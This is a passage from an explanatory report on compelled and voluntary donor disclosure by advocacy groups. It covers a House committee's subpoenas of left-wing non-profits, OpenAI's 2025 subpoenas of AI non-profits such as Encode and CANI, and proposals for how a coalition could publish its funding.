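The groups' lawyers argued that the committee was punishing political views and had no valid legislative purpose. They relied on *NAACP v. Alabama*, in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining a civil rights group's membership list in 1958, and on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, which struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists in 2021. The committee answered that the demands in those cases had no connection to a legitimate government interest. That is wrong about *Bonta*, where the Court accepted that California had an important interest in preventing charity fraud but objected that the state was collecting far more names than it needed. The committee's demand for the names of all large foreign donors has a similar weakness.

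The committee's best argument is that it is asking about money and structure rather than opinions, and that Congress can't judge whether tax law has a gap without seeing how a real arrangement works. Its earlier letters make this harder to believe. The House Ways and Means Committee's first letter to The People's Forum (2025) cited the group's statement on a pro-Palestinian protest and an open letter against a visit by Israel's prime minister. The February letter asked "why, and if" BreakThrough News deserved its tax exemption, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Rep. Jason Smith targets press as chair of Ways and Means Committee* (2026).

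The groups compare the inquiry to the anti-communist investigations of the 1950s, as does the joint statement in the New York Immigration Coalition's *71 Organizations in Solidarity With The People’s Forum Against House Investigation* (2026). The committee rejects the comparison, but one of the precedents it relies on most, *Barenblatt v. United States*, comes from those investigations. In that case, the Supreme Court voted five to four in 1959 to uphold the conviction of a teacher who had refused to tell a House committee whether he was a communist.

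BreakThrough News says that no outsider directs its journalism and that lawmakers are "falsely claiming that our political views and reporting are part of some foreign plot". Stern (2026), of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, calls the subpoena an attack on journalism but acknowledges the outlet's deep ties to the Party for Socialism and Liberation. Both could be right about press freedom even if Singham had more influence over the outlet than it admits.

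#### Where the dispute stands

In October, Smith gave the groups until the 20th to comply and threatened to question 21 people under oath, including journalists. The People's Forum and BreakThrough News refused again but said they were open to narrower requests. Vlădescu found no published reply from Tricontinental. BreakThrough News called the threat "coercive retaliation" against its staff, according to The Tribune's *Neville Roy Singham linked non-profits reject US Congress diktat*. By late November, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker had recorded no further step against the outlet.

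The committee may run out of time, because House subpoenas normally lapse when a Congress ends, which this one does on 3 January 2027. *Congressional Oversight Isn't a Crime*, by the law professor Steve Vladeck, notes that Democrats are about to take over congressional committees after the midterm elections. Smith's successor could reissue the subpoenas but seems unlikely to.

A criminal case remains possible. Truthout's *House Republicans Subpoena Left-Wing Groups as Trump Admin Assembles Blacklists* cites reports that a New York grand jury is investigating Singham over possible FARA violations. He had not been charged when the article was published in July. His American citizenship, which the groups' lawyers have pointed out, would not settle the matter, because FARA's definition of a foreign principal includes a person outside the United States unless he is both a citizen and permanently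 resident in the country. If Singham has settled in Shanghai, a group that did political work at his request might have to register even if he never took orders from the Chinese government. Prosecutors would still have to explain how such a case resembled traditional espionage, or depart from Bondi's policy.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also compel disclosure if they are already in court. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, over its plan to become a for-profit company. It used the case to subpoena at least three AI non-profits, according to The San Francisco Standard's *OpenAI thinks its critics are funded by billionaires*. OpenAI suspected that Musk or other rivals were secretly paying its critics, and no foreign state was involved.

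One of the three, Encode, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI subpoenaed documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and Encode's communications with him and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said no such documents existed. He later said the subpoena had also sought Encode's private communications about a California AI safety bill, which would reveal much more about OpenAI's opponents in the legislature than about their funding.

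OpenAI had more reason to wonder about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which helped write a bill to block the company's restructuring. CANI did not disclose its members or funders. Its president, Jeffrey Gardner, was a lawyer and exam tutor in New York with no record of political work, and his name did not appear on CANI's website. OpenAI subpoenaed CANI in May 2025 and complained to California's political ethics regulator that Gardner might be "a prop" to hide the real funders.

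OpenAI also cited much weaker evidence, noting that Gardner rented his home from a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and that CANI's positions echoed Musk's. Shared arguments are as weak a sign of hidden backing here as in the dispute over data centres.

A founding member of CANI told The San Francisco Standard that the group stayed anonymous because its members feared retaliation from OpenAI. This reason is believable, and the subpoena made it more so. But a group with a hidden sponsor would give the same reason, and CANI's silence left outsiders unable to tell whether it had one. A judge can narrow an excessive subpoena, but a small non-profit must first pay a lawyer to object.

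### What a coalition can publish voluntarily

A coalition that publishes its donor list before anyone demands it can choose what to reveal and treat every donor alike. Northmere's coalition could list each gift above $5,000 once a year, with the amount, the purpose and any conditions. If the money came from a donor-advised fund, the list should name the person who recommended the grant. The coalition would have to refuse some gifts because the donors would not agree to these disclosures.

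Donors who face real danger need an exception. The coalition could give their names to an outside accountant, who would publish the total they gave and confirm that none of it came from a government, a political party or an AI developer. CANI could have answered much of OpenAI's complaint this way without naming anyone. The accountant could still miss a donor who was passing on someone else's money, so the coalition should keep the anonymous share small, perhaps 5% of its income.

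A cap on funding from any one source works only if the coalition traces money to its original donor. Suppose the limit is 20% of a $500,000 budget, or $100,000. Three foundations that each give $75,000 would comply, but if one businessman finances all three, he provides 45% of the budget. A new coalition often begins with a single donor, so it could publish that donor's share and set a deadline of, say, two years to get below the limit. Foreign donors should face the same cap as domestic ones.

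Each public letter could also include a line naming the person who wrote the first draft, that person's employer, and the organisations that asked for substantial changes. A secretary who secretly worked for a state could still write the draft under his own name. But over twenty letters, the signatories might notice that he kept removing references to one country's developers, and they could ask someone else to write the next one.
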